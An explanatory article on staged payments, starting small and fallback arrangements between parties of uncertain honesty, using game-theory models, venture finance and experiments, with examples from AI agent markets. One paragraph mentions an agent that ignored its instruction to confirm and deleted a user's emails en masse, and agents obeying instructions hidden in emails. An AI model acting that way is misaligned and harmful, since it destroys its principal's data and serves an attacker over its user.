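# Staged commitment and fallback arrangements between agents of uncertain trustworthiness

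## The decision when an assessment of another agent settles nothing

Staged commitment and fallback arrangements are ways of doing business with a party whose honesty is in doubt. A homeowner who pays a builder in instalments uses one, and so does a landlord who holds a deposit. Neither knows whether the other side is trustworthy, but both will lose less if they have misjudged it. People and firms have long used such arrangements. These arrangements now also matter to AI agents, which are programs that negotiate, buy and hire on somebody's behalf.

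In the simplest case, a buyer wants a job done and a seller offers to do it. Either may be a person, a firm or an AI system, and either may act for a *principal*, the person or organisation whose agent it is. The buyer can deal or refuse. If it deals, the seller may deliver or may *default*, which means failing to deliver, return or pay what it promised. The buyer would most like to know the seller's *integrity*, its disposition to keep its promises when breaking them would benefit it, but often the buyer has investigated and still does not know.

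### The break-even probability

In an invented example, whose numbers stay the same throughout, a job in ten equal parts is worth 1,000 to the buyer and costs the seller 400, and the price is 600. If the job is completed and paid for, the buyer gains 400 and the seller gains 200. From its assessment, the buyer puts the chance that the seller is honest between 0.4 and 0.7, with 0.55 as the best estimate. The seller wants the whole price in advance. Once paid, an honest seller does the job, while a dishonest one keeps the 600 and does nothing.

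Write p for the chance that the seller is honest. Prepaying is worth, on average,

p × 400 − (1 − p) × 600.

Refusing is worth 0. Dealing gains 400 if the other agent is honest and loses 600 if it isn't, so if p is the chance of honesty, dealing is worth 400p − 600(1 − p), or 1,000p − 600. The two choices are worth the same when p is 0.6. This *break-even probability* is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain, here 600/(600 + 400).

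In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman described the same rule as a bet. A person should place trust if the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, p/(1 − p), exceeds the ratio of the loss to the gain. Here the loss-to-gain ratio is 600/400, or 1.5, and p/(1 − p) equals 1.5 when p = 0.6.

The buyer's range includes values on both sides of that point. Prepayment is worth −200 at 0.4 and +100 at 0.7. This assessment is *inconclusive*, meaning that its plausible range includes some values that favour dealing and others that favour refusing.

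If the best estimate of the probability that the seller is honest is 0.55, prepayment is worth 0.55 × 400 − 0.45 × 600 = −50 to the buyer, so a risk-neutral buyer considering a single deal on these terms should refuse. This is still a poor result, because the seller is more likely honest than not, and if it is honest, the buyer forgoes a gain of 400 and the seller a gain of 200. The break-even probability of 0.6 depends on the terms of payment rather than on the seller, so the same doubtful seller may be worth dealing with on different terms.

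### Agents that buy from and hire other agents

AI agents have begun to face this choice with real money. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week market in which its Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 of its employees, and no human approved the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) records 186 deals worth just over $4,000, after which the employees met to exchange the goods. On 7 May 2026 Amazon Web Services launched a system through which agents pay for data and for the work of other agents, as Tech Times reported. On 30 June the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire and pay one another, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

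The amount of this trade is hard to estimate, and the headline figures are misleading. Most public data concern x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. It traced the wallets at both ends and found that in 21% of the payments a wallet paid itself or the money went round a provably closed loop, while another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. The independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, a range that cannot be narrowed from the blockchain record.

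Other counts give similar results. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments and other suspicious flows left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents rather than ordinary scripts, though Hodge concedes that the test may miss agents that keep buying a single service. The totals depend heavily on the counting rule. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports only 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049. The data vendor Bitquery found $2.6 billion of x402-style payments in August 2026, but nearly nine tenths of it passed through one contract that moves tokens between blockchains, and agents on Base and Polygon accounted for about $57,000.

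The payments are also tiny. More than 87% of those on Base are between $0.0001 and $0.10, according to a Chainalysis count cited in wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. A buyer can write off a failed purchase of that size, so hardly any safeguard would be worth the trouble. The choice between dealing and refusing becomes serious when one agent hires another for a whole job. The market for such jobs is still small, but products that support it are now on sale.

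### Why more assessment may not settle it

The obvious response to an inconclusive assessment is to investigate further. Coleman says that the party deciding whether to trust seeks information to push its estimate well above or well below the critical point. Sometimes this works. In the example, a buyer who could learn in advance whether the seller is honest would deal only with an honest one, for an average gain of 0.55 × 400 = 220, so no investigation is worth more than 220.

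Realistic investigations are worth much less. A background check that clears every honest seller but also half of the dishonest ones is worth 220 − 0.45 × 0.5 × 600 = 85, before subtracting its price. The buyer may still be unable to decide after the check, because if the seller passes, the range of 0.4 to 0.7 moves up to about 0.57 to 0.82, which still contains 0.6.

An assessment can also take longer than the decision allows. Coleman retells a story about the London merchant bank Hambros. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned on a Friday afternoon and needed £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would otherwise keep his ship over the weekend, at a cost of at least £20,000. A thorough credit check finished on Monday would have been too late to help the shipowner or the bank. The manager, who later called such a decision "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity",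 arranged the payment within minutes and without a contract.

Past conduct is usually the best evidence available, but it may not carry over to higher stakes. A seller that has honestly supplied a thousand ten-cent data lookups has passed up a thousand chances to cheat someone of ten cents. In the example, the seller would gain 400 more by defaulting than by doing the job. The good record is consistent with either an honest seller or a dishonest one waiting for a larger sum.

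The party under assessment can also influence the assessor's judgment. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* examines recruiters in network marketing, a business in which each recruit sells to friends and family and enlists them. The recruiters tell stories that make the costs of doing this look like benefits. The recruit then weighs gain against loss sensibly, but uses values the recruiter supplied.

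A further difficulty with AI agents is that the agent a buyer assessed may not be the one it deals with. An operator can put a different model behind the same name, rewrite the instructions, or hand the identity to somebody else. The choice of model alone makes a visible difference. Anthropic ran parallel versions of its market with different models representing the same people. Claude Opus 4.5 sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 sold it to the same buyer for $38.

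Public registries of agents do not yet solve this problem. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a blockchain standard from January 2026 under which agents register an identity and clients leave ratings. Each identity is a transferable token, and the file that describes the agent is stored outside the blockchain at an address that can change. Ratings are tied to the agent's ID number, so whoever acquires the token also acquires the reputation.

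By 13 May 2026 the registries on three blockchains held 173,473 agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed any service. The ratings are even less reliable, because an owner may not rate their own agent but can open a second wallet and rate it from there. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers as coordinated fakes, and removing their reviews left 87% of the rated agents on Base with no valid rating. Even after studying such a record for a long time, a buyer might know little about the seller.

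### Inability and dishonesty

So far the seller in the example has been able to do the job, and the only doubt has been whether it is honest. Real sellers may also be honest but unable to deliver. Coleman distinguishes capability from integrity, and notes that the Hambros manager had to believe in both the shipowner's honesty and his ability to repay. If an honest seller fails one time in ten and the buyer then loses the money, the chance of honesty that the buyer needs rises from 0.6 to about 0.67. The expected value of prepaying a seller with a 0.55 chance of being honest falls from −50 to −105.

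The two failures look the same to the buyer, because in both cases 600 is gone and the job isn't done, but they need different remedies. A deposit that the seller forfeits on default can make cheating unprofitable, but against incompetence it can at best discourage a seller that knows its own limits from taking the job. A test of skill can screen out incompetent sellers, but a capable cheat will pass it. Inspecting the work before paying helps against both failures if the buyer can tell good work from bad.

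In the Anthropic market, people with a weaker model did worse even though nobody cheated. For the same item, a stronger model got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. The people with the weaker model rated their deals as no less fair than the others did, so they were unlikely to complain or ask for a better agent.

AI agents can also fail in a way that fits neither inability nor bad intent well. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. In the first, a director at Meta had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it lost track of the instruction and began deleting her emails en masse, which is a case of inability. In the second, an attacker hides instructions in an email, which the agent then reads and obeys. The bad intent in this case belongs to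 an outsider, not to the agent or its principal. A deposit would give the principal a reason to secure its agent better, but it would not deter the attacker, who has no money in it.

### What an arrangement can change

If the buyer cannot learn much more about the seller, it can still change the terms, for example to reduce what the seller gains by defaulting. A dishonest seller that takes the 600 and does nothing is 400 better off than if it had done the job, because it saves the cost of the work. If default would also cost it more than 400, even a dishonest seller does better by delivering. This raises the chance that the job gets done, even though the chance that the seller is honest is still 0.55.

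Even a modest chance of recovery can make prepayment worthwhile. Suppose that after a default the buyer sometimes gets its whole 600 back. At the best estimate of 0.55, prepayment breaks even if the chance of recovery is 19%. A 56% chance is enough for it to at least break even across the entire range of estimates, down to 0.4. Stablecoin payments have almost no such protection by default. Tech Times points out that they fall outside chargeback, the procedure by which a card network reverses a disputed payment, and that no clearly named party is liable when an agent makes an unauthorised purchase.

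An arrangement can also change who decides. The buyer's agent may let a third party make the choice or judge the finished work, or it may refer the matter to a human with authority over it. Current payment systems do not always allow this. In x402, as Hodge describes it, the agent signs the payment and an intermediary broadcasts it with no review in between, so there is no point at which to add a hold or a confirmation step.

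The parties can still change the size of the risk and how long it lasts. *Exposure* is the most a party can lose at a given moment if the other defaults. Under full prepayment, the buyer's exposure is 600 from the moment it pays until the job is done. The longer that takes, the more time there is for the seller's circumstances to change, or for an operator to replace the model behind an AI seller. Reducing the exposure directly lowers the break-even probability. With 300 at risk and the gain still 400, it drops to 300/700, or about 0.43, and dealing with a seller who has a 0.55 probability of performing is worth +85 on average.

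Paying after delivery would remove the buyer's exposure but move the risk to the seller. The seller would spend 400 on the work and then either gain 200 or lose the 400, so it would need at least a 0.67 chance that the buyer is honest, a stricter condition than the buyer faced. As long as the whole job and the whole price change hands at once, one of them has to bear a risk of that size.

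## Dividing a commitment into stages

The job in the example has ten parts, so the buyer can pay 60 for the first part, inspect it on delivery, and then decide whether to pay for the next. If the first part is missing or bad, the buyer stops, having paid 60 instead of 600. A *stage* is a part of a commitment that the parties complete and check before starting the next.

Each stage requires a payment, a handover and an inspection, which together cost the buyer 5 in the example.

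### How many stages

With n equal stages, the buyer prepays 600/n each time. Assume for now that a dishonest seller defaults at once: it takes the first payment and does nothing. With probability 0.45 the buyer then loses that payment and one overhead of 5. With probability 0.55 it gets the whole job and pays the overhead n times. Dishonesty and overhead together cost it, on average,

0.45 × 600/n + 0.55 × 5n + 0.45 × 5.

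Adding stages reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where the two effects cancel, at 270/n² = 2.75, so n is about 9.9. With ten stages the cost is 27 + 27.5 + 2.25 = 56.75. A buyer who knew in advance whether the seller was trustworthy, and had no overhead, would expect 220. Subtracting the cost makes the staged deal worth about 163, compared with −55 for the single prepayment with one overhead of 5.

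The break-even probability also falls. The buyer now stands to gain 350 (400 less ten overheads) or lose 65, so it breaks even at 65/415, or about 0.16. The whole range from 0.4 to 0.7 is far above that, so an assessment that was inconclusive for a single prepayment is good enough for this deal.

The exact number of stages has little effect on the deal's value to the buyer, which is 150 with five stages and 149 with twenty. In general, the best number is √((1 − p)L/(pk)), where p is honesty, L is the total the buyer prepays and k is the overhead per stage. This gives about 13 stages when p is 0.4 and about 7 when p is 0.7. The overhead has a bigger effect on the deal's value. If each stage cost 50 to run, the best number would be three, and the deal would be worth only 25.

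Overhead is also probably why people seldom divide a deal into very small stages. The forum post *Iterated Trust Kickstarters* takes up a problem from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which two partners each put in $1 million and gain $500,000 if both do, but either can run off with the other's money. The post proposes that they put in $10 at a time. This would take 100,000 rounds, and with an overhead of $5 a round, it would cost as much as the partners stand to gain. The post suggests that smaller pieces are too much trouble, which is why contractors ask for half in advance and half on completion.

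In the example, paying half up front and half later is a decent compromise. The buyer risks 300 and breaks even if the probability that the seller is honest is 0.43. The seller spends 400 on the work and has already received 300, so it risks 100 to gain 200 and needs only a one-in-three chance that the buyer will pay the rest.

These results depend on how reliably the buyer inspects each part. If the buyer notices a worthless part only half the time, a dishonest seller collects about two payments before the buyer stops, and the value of the ten-stage deal falls from 163 to about 134. Payment systems for AI agents have lowered part of the overhead by making very small transfers cheap, but someone still has to inspect the work.

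### A seller that waits

A dishonest seller may earn more by defaulting late than by defaulting at once. If a job is split into ten equal stages, the seller earns 60 by taking the first payment and leaving. A patient cheat would instead complete nine stages, at a profit of 20 each, and then keep the tenth payment without doing the work. This earns it 240, compared with 200 for finishing the job.

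A default on the last stage still leaves the buyer 300 ahead, before overhead, because it has paid 600 for nine parts worth 900. In general, a default on stage k leaves it with 40k − 100, which is a loss of 60 on the first stage, a loss of 20 on the second and a gain from the third on. The assumption that the seller defaults at once was therefore the worst case. If the dishonest seller waits for the last stage, the ten-stage deal is worth 305 to the buyer rather than 163.

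Now suppose the buyer cautiously begins with one part for 60, then orders three for 180, then the remaining six for 360. This is *starting small*, or gradualism, which means beginning with low stakes and raising them as the other side performs. It saves overhead and reserves the largest payment for a seller with a record, but a dishonest seller can build the same record. Raising the stakes rewards *imitation*, which is behaving well for now in order to be trusted with more. The dishonest seller performs the first two stages for a profit of 80, then takes the 360 without delivering and leaves with 440. The buyer has paid 600 for four parts worth 400, a loss of 200.

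The table gives the buyer's expected value for four schedules of prepayment, after overhead and at an honesty of 0.55.

| Prepayments | Dishonest seller defaults at once | Dishonest seller waits for the last stage | Where default pays the seller most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −55 | −55 | the only stage |
| 60, ten times | 163 | 305 | last stage |
| 60, 180, 360 | 183 | 115 | last stage |
| 360, 180, 60 | 48 | 340 | first stage |

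The rising schedule does best against a seller that cheats at the first payment, but does much worse than equal stages against one that plans ahead. It is still better than refusing, since even at an honesty of 0.4 it is worth 25 against a seller that plans ahead. The falling schedule has the opposite fault, because it offers the largest sum before the seller has done anything.

These figures also assume that each part is useful on its own, like a batch of translated pages. If the parts are worth nothing until all ten are in place, as with a bridge, a default on the last of ten equal stages leaves the buyer 600 behind. The deal is then worth −100 against a patient cheat, which is worse than paying everything in advance. The ten inspections the buyer paid for could not have predicted the default. The seller could also stay and ask for more money before doing the tenth part, since the missing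 part is then worth 1,000 to the buyer.

### The last stage

A known last stage is a problem even when each part is useful on its own. At the tenth stage the buyer pays 60 for a part worth 100, so it gains 40 if the seller delivers and loses 60 if not, and the break-even probability of delivery is again 0.6. If honest and dishonest sellers would both have delivered the first nine parts, the buyer has learned nothing from receiving them, and its best estimate of that probability is still 0.55. The buyer should therefore not prepay for the tenth part if it considers only future gains and losses.

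A seller that foresees this will treat the ninth stage as the last and default there. The buyer foresees that and refuses to prepay the ninth stage, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage. If the buyer were certain that the seller was purely self-interested, this reasoning would extend to the first stage and no deal would start.

If the seller might be honest, the unravelling from the last stage stops early. If every dishonest seller defaulted on the ninth stage, a seller that performed it would have to be honest. The buyer would then prepay the tenth, and the dishonest sellers would have done better to wait. Leaving overhead aside, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when just under one dishonest seller in five defaults on the ninth stage and the buyer prepays the tenth two times in three. A performed ninth stage then raises the buyer's estimate that the seller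 is honest to exactly 0.6, and a dishonest seller earns 60 on average whether it defaults on the ninth or waits to see if the buyer prepays the tenth. Nobody defaults on the first eight stages, so the buyer's doubt costs it something only at the end of the job.

The problem is smaller still when the parties don't know which job will be the last, because a seller that may get more work has something to lose by defaulting at any stage. Suppose that after each finished job there is some fixed chance of another on the same terms, and that the buyer drops a seller that defaults. If the buyer prepays whole jobs, a purely self-interested seller gains 400 by defaulting and will perform only if the chance of another job is at least two in three. With ten stages, it never gains more than 40 by defaulting, and a chance of one in six is enough. This assumes that a seller that has cheated one buyer cannot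 find another.

Dividing a single job into stages is awkward because both sides know how many stages there are. Pitchford and Snyder (2004) showed that splitting an investment into pieces can work if the buyer and seller don't know how long their relationship will last and it could continue indefinitely. Martin and Schlag (2019), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, object that this requires infinitely many pieces and that the seller never delivers the whole good.

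One proposal is to divide a deal into finitely many pieces that usually shrink towards the end. It rests on the assumption that nobody breaks off a deal for a negligible gain, because working out how to cheat is a bother or being caught is embarrassing. The last act should then be almost no burden to the party that performs it and matter a great deal to the other. The ferryman of Greek myth is an example. If a passenger pays in advance, the ferryman may leave him on the bank, but a passenger who has already landed may refuse to pay. So the ferryman rows across, the passenger pays at the dock while still aboard, and the ferryman lets him off. Car sales often follow a similar order, in which the seller hands over the papers, the buyer pays, and the seller then hands over the key.

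Their method can work for the ten-part job. Suppose neither side will leave for a gain of 20 or less. The seller does four parts and receives 280, then three more for 200, two for 100, and the last one for 20. When the buyer is about to pay the 100, it still owes 120 in total and expects one more part worth 100, so leaving would gain it 20. When the seller is about to do the last part, it faces a cost of 40 for a payment of 20, so leaving would also gain it 20. Neither side can gain more than 20 by leaving at any other point. If the buyer instead paid 60 after each part, it could gain 60 by skipping the final payment.

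In Martin and Schlag's numerical example, a deal takes 50 rounds with equal pieces but 18 with shrinking ones if the parties ignore gains of up to 1% of the total surplus. If they ignore gains of up to 5%, it takes 10 rounds with equal pieces and 7 with shrinking ones. When the parties are impatient, so that a payoff one step later counts for 10% less, the deal with shrinking pieces takes 50 rounds instead of 18 at the 1% threshold.

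The advice to shrink the pieces is consistent with the table, where a falling schedule did badly, because the two cases differ in who goes first. In the table, the buyer prepays a seller that may be dishonest. In the four-step schedule, the seller works before each payment, so the buyer has nothing at risk and the seller risks up to 160, the cost of the first four parts. The seller needs a chance of about 0.44 that the buyer will pay, compared with 0.67 if it did the whole job on credit. Martin and Schlag also assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, including how small a gain the other will ignore. That assumption is doubtful for software. A program that maximises profit may not ignore even tiny gains, since it may have no sense of embarrassment and may need almost no effort to calculate them.

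As early as 1995, Sandholm and Lesser studied how programs can make exchanges when no outside authority enforces them, in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*.

### Watson's models of starting small

The rising schedule failed because the stakes rose too fast for a seller that could wait. Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether a slower rise would work and how slow it has to be. In Sobel's 1985 loan model, the lender does not know whether the borrower is a friend or an enemy, and the loans grow gradually.

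In 1999 the economist Joel Watson published two papers on partnerships in which neither partner knows whether the other is good or bad. The partners jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides separately at every moment whether to cooperate or betray. Higher stakes raise the gains from both cooperating and betraying. A bad partner will eventually betray, while two good partners could cooperate indefinitely if each knew the other was good.

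Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999; journal version 2002) shows that cooperation between good partners is viable however suspicious they are at the start, because they can make the opening loss as small as they like without reducing the value of a lasting partnership. If the job in the example could be divided into smaller pieces, even a buyer that put the probability of an honest seller at 0.05 could order a first piece for 6. Its expected loss would be 5.70, against an expected gain of about 20, provided that dishonest sellers took the 6 and left.

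It is hard to get a bad partner to betray at low stakes, because it will do so only if high stakes are not coming soon. In the example, a dishonest seller that could default on a stage of 60 or wait for one of 180 would default on the 60 only if it valued money one stage later at less than about 22% of money now. A schedule that filters out bad partners early must therefore also delay high stakes for good partners.

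The two papers differ in whether the partners can be held to such a schedule. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson finds that good and bad partners separate quickly in the equilibria that serve the partners best, judged by what each knows about itself at the outset. But once the bad partners have left, the remaining partners know they are dealing with someone good, and only the schedule keeps the stakes low, so they will want to skip ahead. A bad partner that expects this will wait through the early period and betray after the stakes jump.

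Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, asks which plan partners would keep if they could revise it as they go. A strong condition on renegotiation leaves only one equilibrium, in which the partners still start small. In that equilibrium, the stakes rise faster and good and bad partners are distinguished sooner when both sides doubt each other than when only one does. A plausible reason is that a bad partner who waits for higher stakes risks being betrayed first.

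### A worked case

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) applies the second approach to a setting closer to the buyer and seller. In each period, a principal chooses a level of trust α between 0 and 1, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. If the agent cooperates, each gains α per unit of time. If it betrays, the relationship ends, the agent gains αx and the principal loses αc. Only the agent knows x, its temptation to betray. Both discount the future at rate r, so permanent cooperation at full trust is worth 1/r to each. An agent is called good if its x is below 1/r and bad if it is above.

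In this model, calling an agent "good" means only that it cooperates because the relationship is worth more to it than betrayal. Such an agent may have no integrity. The dishonest seller in the example would count as good with the prospect of enough further work.

Hua and Watson show that an equilibrium with any trust has no last period. If all remaining agents were going to betray by some final date, the principal would offer nothing on that date, so the agents would betray earlier. Good agents must therefore be able to expect the relationship to continue.

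They then rule out any plan that the principal would want to alter midway. A plan that makes all bad agents betray in the first period fails because the principal would want to jump to full trust in the second. A plan under which they all wait for full trust also fails, because just before granting it the principal would rather repeat the safe period. In the remaining plan, trust rises gradually, and the most tempted agents betray first, with the rest following in order. At each moment, the agent whose turn has come is indifferent between betraying now and waiting slightly longer. As the periods become very short, that indifference fixes the growth rate of trust at r − 1/x, where r is the discount rate and x is that agent's temptation, so trust can never grow faster than the discount rate.

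The starting level has a simple formula. Let F be the share of all possible agents that have not yet betrayed. Along the climb, the growth rate of trust is 1 + rc times the rate at which F shrinks, so α × F^(1+rc) stays constant. At the start F is 1. At the end only the good agents remain, so F equals their share q, and trust is full. Hence

starting level = q^(1+rc).

Hua and Watson solve the case c = 1 with bad types spread evenly over a range, where the starting level is q^(1+r). With r = 0.1 and the example's best estimate of 0.55 for q, the share of good agents, the principal should start at 52% of full stakes. It should start at 36% if q is 0.4 and at 68% if q is 0.7. The buyer could not decide from this assessment whether to prepay, but can use it to choose roughly how much to begin with. A principal would still begin, at about 4%, even if it put q at only 0.05.

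The principal's expected value at any time is the current level divided by r. At the start that is 0.52/r, which is 94% of the 0.55/r it could expect if it knew the agent's type in advance. The gap is small because a betrayal at c = 1 loses the principal only what it would have earned in one unit of time at the same level. If that loss were ten times as large, the principal would start at a level of 0.3 and expect only 55% of the informed value.

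Trust builds slowly. In one of the paper's cases, with r = 0.1 and a third of agents good, trust starts at 0.30. By the formulas, it reaches 0.5 after about 9 units of time, 0.9 after about 33 and the full level after about 83, which is almost seven years if the unit is a month. With a lower share of good agents, trust starts lower and takes longer to reach the full level. The paper also says that making the worst agents worse has the same effect, but its formulas and formal proposition contradict this. Doubling the maximum temptation leaves the starting level unchanged and shortens the time to full trust from about 83 units to about 44, because more of the bad agents are too tempted to wait.

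These models give little support for dividing a ten-part job into stages. A schedule that triples and then doubles the stakes within three stages is very different from the increase the models support, and a job that ends on a known date lacks the open future that makes good agents cooperate. Laboratory experiments have since tested whether people who start small end up cooperating more.

### Staged venture finance

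Venture capital is the best-documented business that works in stages. An investor funds a young company whose founders know more about it than the investor does and may spend the money in their own interest. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* describes staged financing as investing only enough for the entrepreneur to reach the next milestone. It draws on the history of GO Corporation, which Jerry Kaplan built with money from the venture firm Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers.

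If stages guard against misuse of the money, investors should use more of them where misuse is easier to hide or harder to recover from. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested this on a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors monitored more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research and development, and higher market values relative to book values.

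The finding on tangible assets fits the arithmetic of equal stages. An investor can sell machines and buildings if a company fails, but not half-finished research. If the buyer in the example could recover half of any payment it lost, its best number of stages would fall from about ten to seven.

Checking on a company is more expensive for a distant investor, which is a reason to use fewer stages, but the investor also sees less of the company between checks, which is a reason to use more. *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian, 2011) finds that investors farther from a company use more rounds, closer together, with less money in each. The second reason evidently matters more to them.

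Hua and Watson cite both studies as consistent with their model, which predicts a small first investment and a long wait before a public offering where information is poor. The studies support the model only loosely, because more frequent rounds would also make sense if every founder were honest and the investor only wanted to stop funding ideas that didn't work. Neither finding distinguishes dishonest founders from failed ideas or shows that the stakes rise at the pace the model requires.

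Young companies are also more like the bridge than the translated pages, because a product that is three quarters finished may have no buyers. An investor who stops funding a company loses at most the rounds already paid, but the founder can lose years of work, even after meeting every milestone.

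## When starting small helps and when it costs

Starting small delays larger deals with honest partners. When most partners are honest, the trade lost to this delay can outweigh the losses that starting small prevents. Economists had mostly stressed the benefits of starting small until *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) compared a game in which people could start small with one in which they had to trust fully or not at all.

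### A game with and without small steps

The game has a *sender*, in the buyer's position, and a *receiver*, in the seller's. In each round the sender chooses no trust, low trust, medium trust or high trust. The receiver then either returns the trust, which leaves both better off than no trust would, or defaults, which is better for the receiver and worse for the sender. The table gives each player's points per round in the baseline version, with the sender's first.

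| Sender's choice | Receiver returns | Receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No trust (the receiver has no choice to make) | 24, 15 | – |
| Low trust | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| Medium trust | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| High trust | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

The all-or-nothing version removes the low and medium trust options and is otherwise the same. In the theory, some receivers are trustworthy and always return, while the rest care only about their own points and will eventually default. The sender knows the share of trustworthy receivers but not whether its own receiver is one of them.

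The effect of the small steps depends on that share. If it is very low, even low trust is a bad bet, so the sender trusts in neither game. At somewhat higher shares, the sender starts small in the gradual game but still refuses in the all-or-nothing game, so the small steps make a relationship possible and both sides gain.

When the share of trustworthy receivers is above a certain threshold, the sender would risk high trust if it had no smaller option. If it does have one, it tests the receiver first over most of that range. Testing benefits the sender but leaves the receiver worse off, and Kartal and colleagues prove that for some of these shares the receiver loses more than the sender gains. When nearly all receivers are trustworthy, the sender starts with high trust whether or not it has a smaller option, so the option makes no difference.

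The threshold for the baseline game takes a few lines to calculate. Each round has a 0.75 chance of being followed by another, so a steady payoff is worth four times its amount per round. A sender who never trusts earns 24 a round, or 96 in total. High trust in a trustworthy receiver earns 56 a round, or 224. If the receiver defaults at once, the sender earns 0 in the first round and then stops trusting, which is worth 0.75 × 96 = 72. With μ as the share of trustworthy receivers, trusting and refusing are worth the same when

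(1 − μ) × 72 + μ × 224 = 96,

so μ is 24/152, or 0.158. This is the break-even probability again, with a possible loss of 24 and a possible gain of 128. It is much lower than the 0.6 of the ten-part job because a trustworthy receiver brings a gain in every round, while a bad one can do its damage only once.

### Who pays for caution

In theory, the sender never loses from having more levels of trust, because it can ignore them and play as it would in the all-or-nothing game. A trustworthy receiver can lose, because it earns 42 in the first round if the sender starts with high trust but only 22 if the sender starts with low trust.

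The same thing can happen to an honest seller in the example. Suppose there is no overhead and each job has a three-in-four chance of leading to another. An honest seller is worth 1,600 to the buyer, so prepaying whole jobs breaks even when the probability that the seller is honest is 600/2,200, or about 0.27. The buyer puts that probability between 0.4 and 0.7, so it would prepay if it had no other option.

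Now suppose the buyer tests the seller by ordering a single part in place of the first job, and orders whole jobs after that. If the seller is honest, the test loses the buyer 360 and the seller 180. If the seller is dishonest and defaults at once, the test saves the buyer 540. When the chance that the seller is honest is 0.55, the test is worth 0.45 × 540 − 0.55 × 360 = 45 to the buyer, while the loss to honest sellers, averaged over all sellers, is 0.55 × 180 = 99. The buyer prefers to test whenever it puts the chance of honesty below 0.6, but above 0.5 the test reduces the combined earnings of the buyer and honest sellers.

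A dishonest seller may also anticipate the test, deliver the one part and then keep the next 600. In that case the test leaves the buyer about 113 worse off than prepaying from the start, so both the buyer and the honest seller would do better without it.

### What 684 students did

Kartal and colleagues ran the games with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz, in 48 sessions. Each session had eight senders and eight receivers, one of them a computer that always returned. Players played up to 25 matches, each with a new random partner, and a match lasted four rounds on average. The receivers' points shrank by a third with every round, which made later rounds worth less to them, so a receiver who wanted only money should have defaulted on any medium or high trust.

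Each of the four pairs of games had a gradual version and an all-or-nothing version. The second pair raised the sender's loss from a default, and the third lowered the sender's gain from cooperation. The fourth kept the low gain and replaced three of the human receivers with computers that always defaulted. The players knew that there were three computers and that the computers would always default.

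Only one computer in eight is certain to return, so high trust is profitable in the all-or-nothing game only if enough of the human receivers are trustworthy too. In the baseline game, 3.8% of them would be enough. For each pair, the table gives this share, which measures how risky trusting was, and then the joint earnings of sender and receiver. The earnings are scaled so that 0 is what the two earn with no trust and 1 is what they earn with full cooperation.

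| Pair of games | Human receivers who must be trustworthy | Gradual | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8% | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Larger loss from default | 15.0% | 0.266 | 0.314 |
| Smaller gain from cooperation | 23.8% | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| Smaller gain, three computers that default | 41.7% | 0.130 | 0.012 |

Small steps reduced joint earnings where trusting was least risky and raised them where it was most risky. The differences in the two middle pairs were not statistically significant.

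The senders' choices explain most of this. In the riskiest all-or-nothing game, 61% of senders gave no trust in the first two rounds, compared with 22% in the baseline. In every gradual game, low trust was the most common first choice, at 54% to 69%. Senders tested their partners about as often in the baseline game, where they had little need to, as in the riskiest one.

The joint figures make the all-or-nothing game look better than it was, however, because they include what human receivers gained by defaulting. In the baseline game, the pair earns 80 points when the receiver defaults on high trust but only 54 when the receiver returns low trust, so a large betrayal raises the joint score more than a small honest deal does. Receivers in the all-or-nothing baseline scored 1.055 on their own scale, more than full cooperation would have given them and reachable only by defaulting. The senders'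 scores, 0.121 without small steps and 0.079 with them, did not differ significantly.

In the ten-part job, a seller that defaults on a prepayment creates nothing and keeps the buyer's money. The joint figures count that money as a gain to the seller, so they understate the case for starting small for anyone who gives no weight to a cheat's gains.

In the riskiest pair of games, the benefit of small steps went to the senders, mainly as smaller losses. They scored −0.135 in the all-or-nothing game and −0.011 in the gradual one, so even with small steps they did no better than if they had never trusted anyone.

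### How receivers respond to a test

A returned small favour was weak evidence of trustworthiness. In the first round of the baseline gradual game, 59% of the human receivers who were given low trust returned it, but only 24% of those given high trust did. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at most about two in five of those who returned low trust would also have returned high trust. Many receivers wrote in a later questionnaire that they had copied the trustworthy computer in the hope of getting more trust later.

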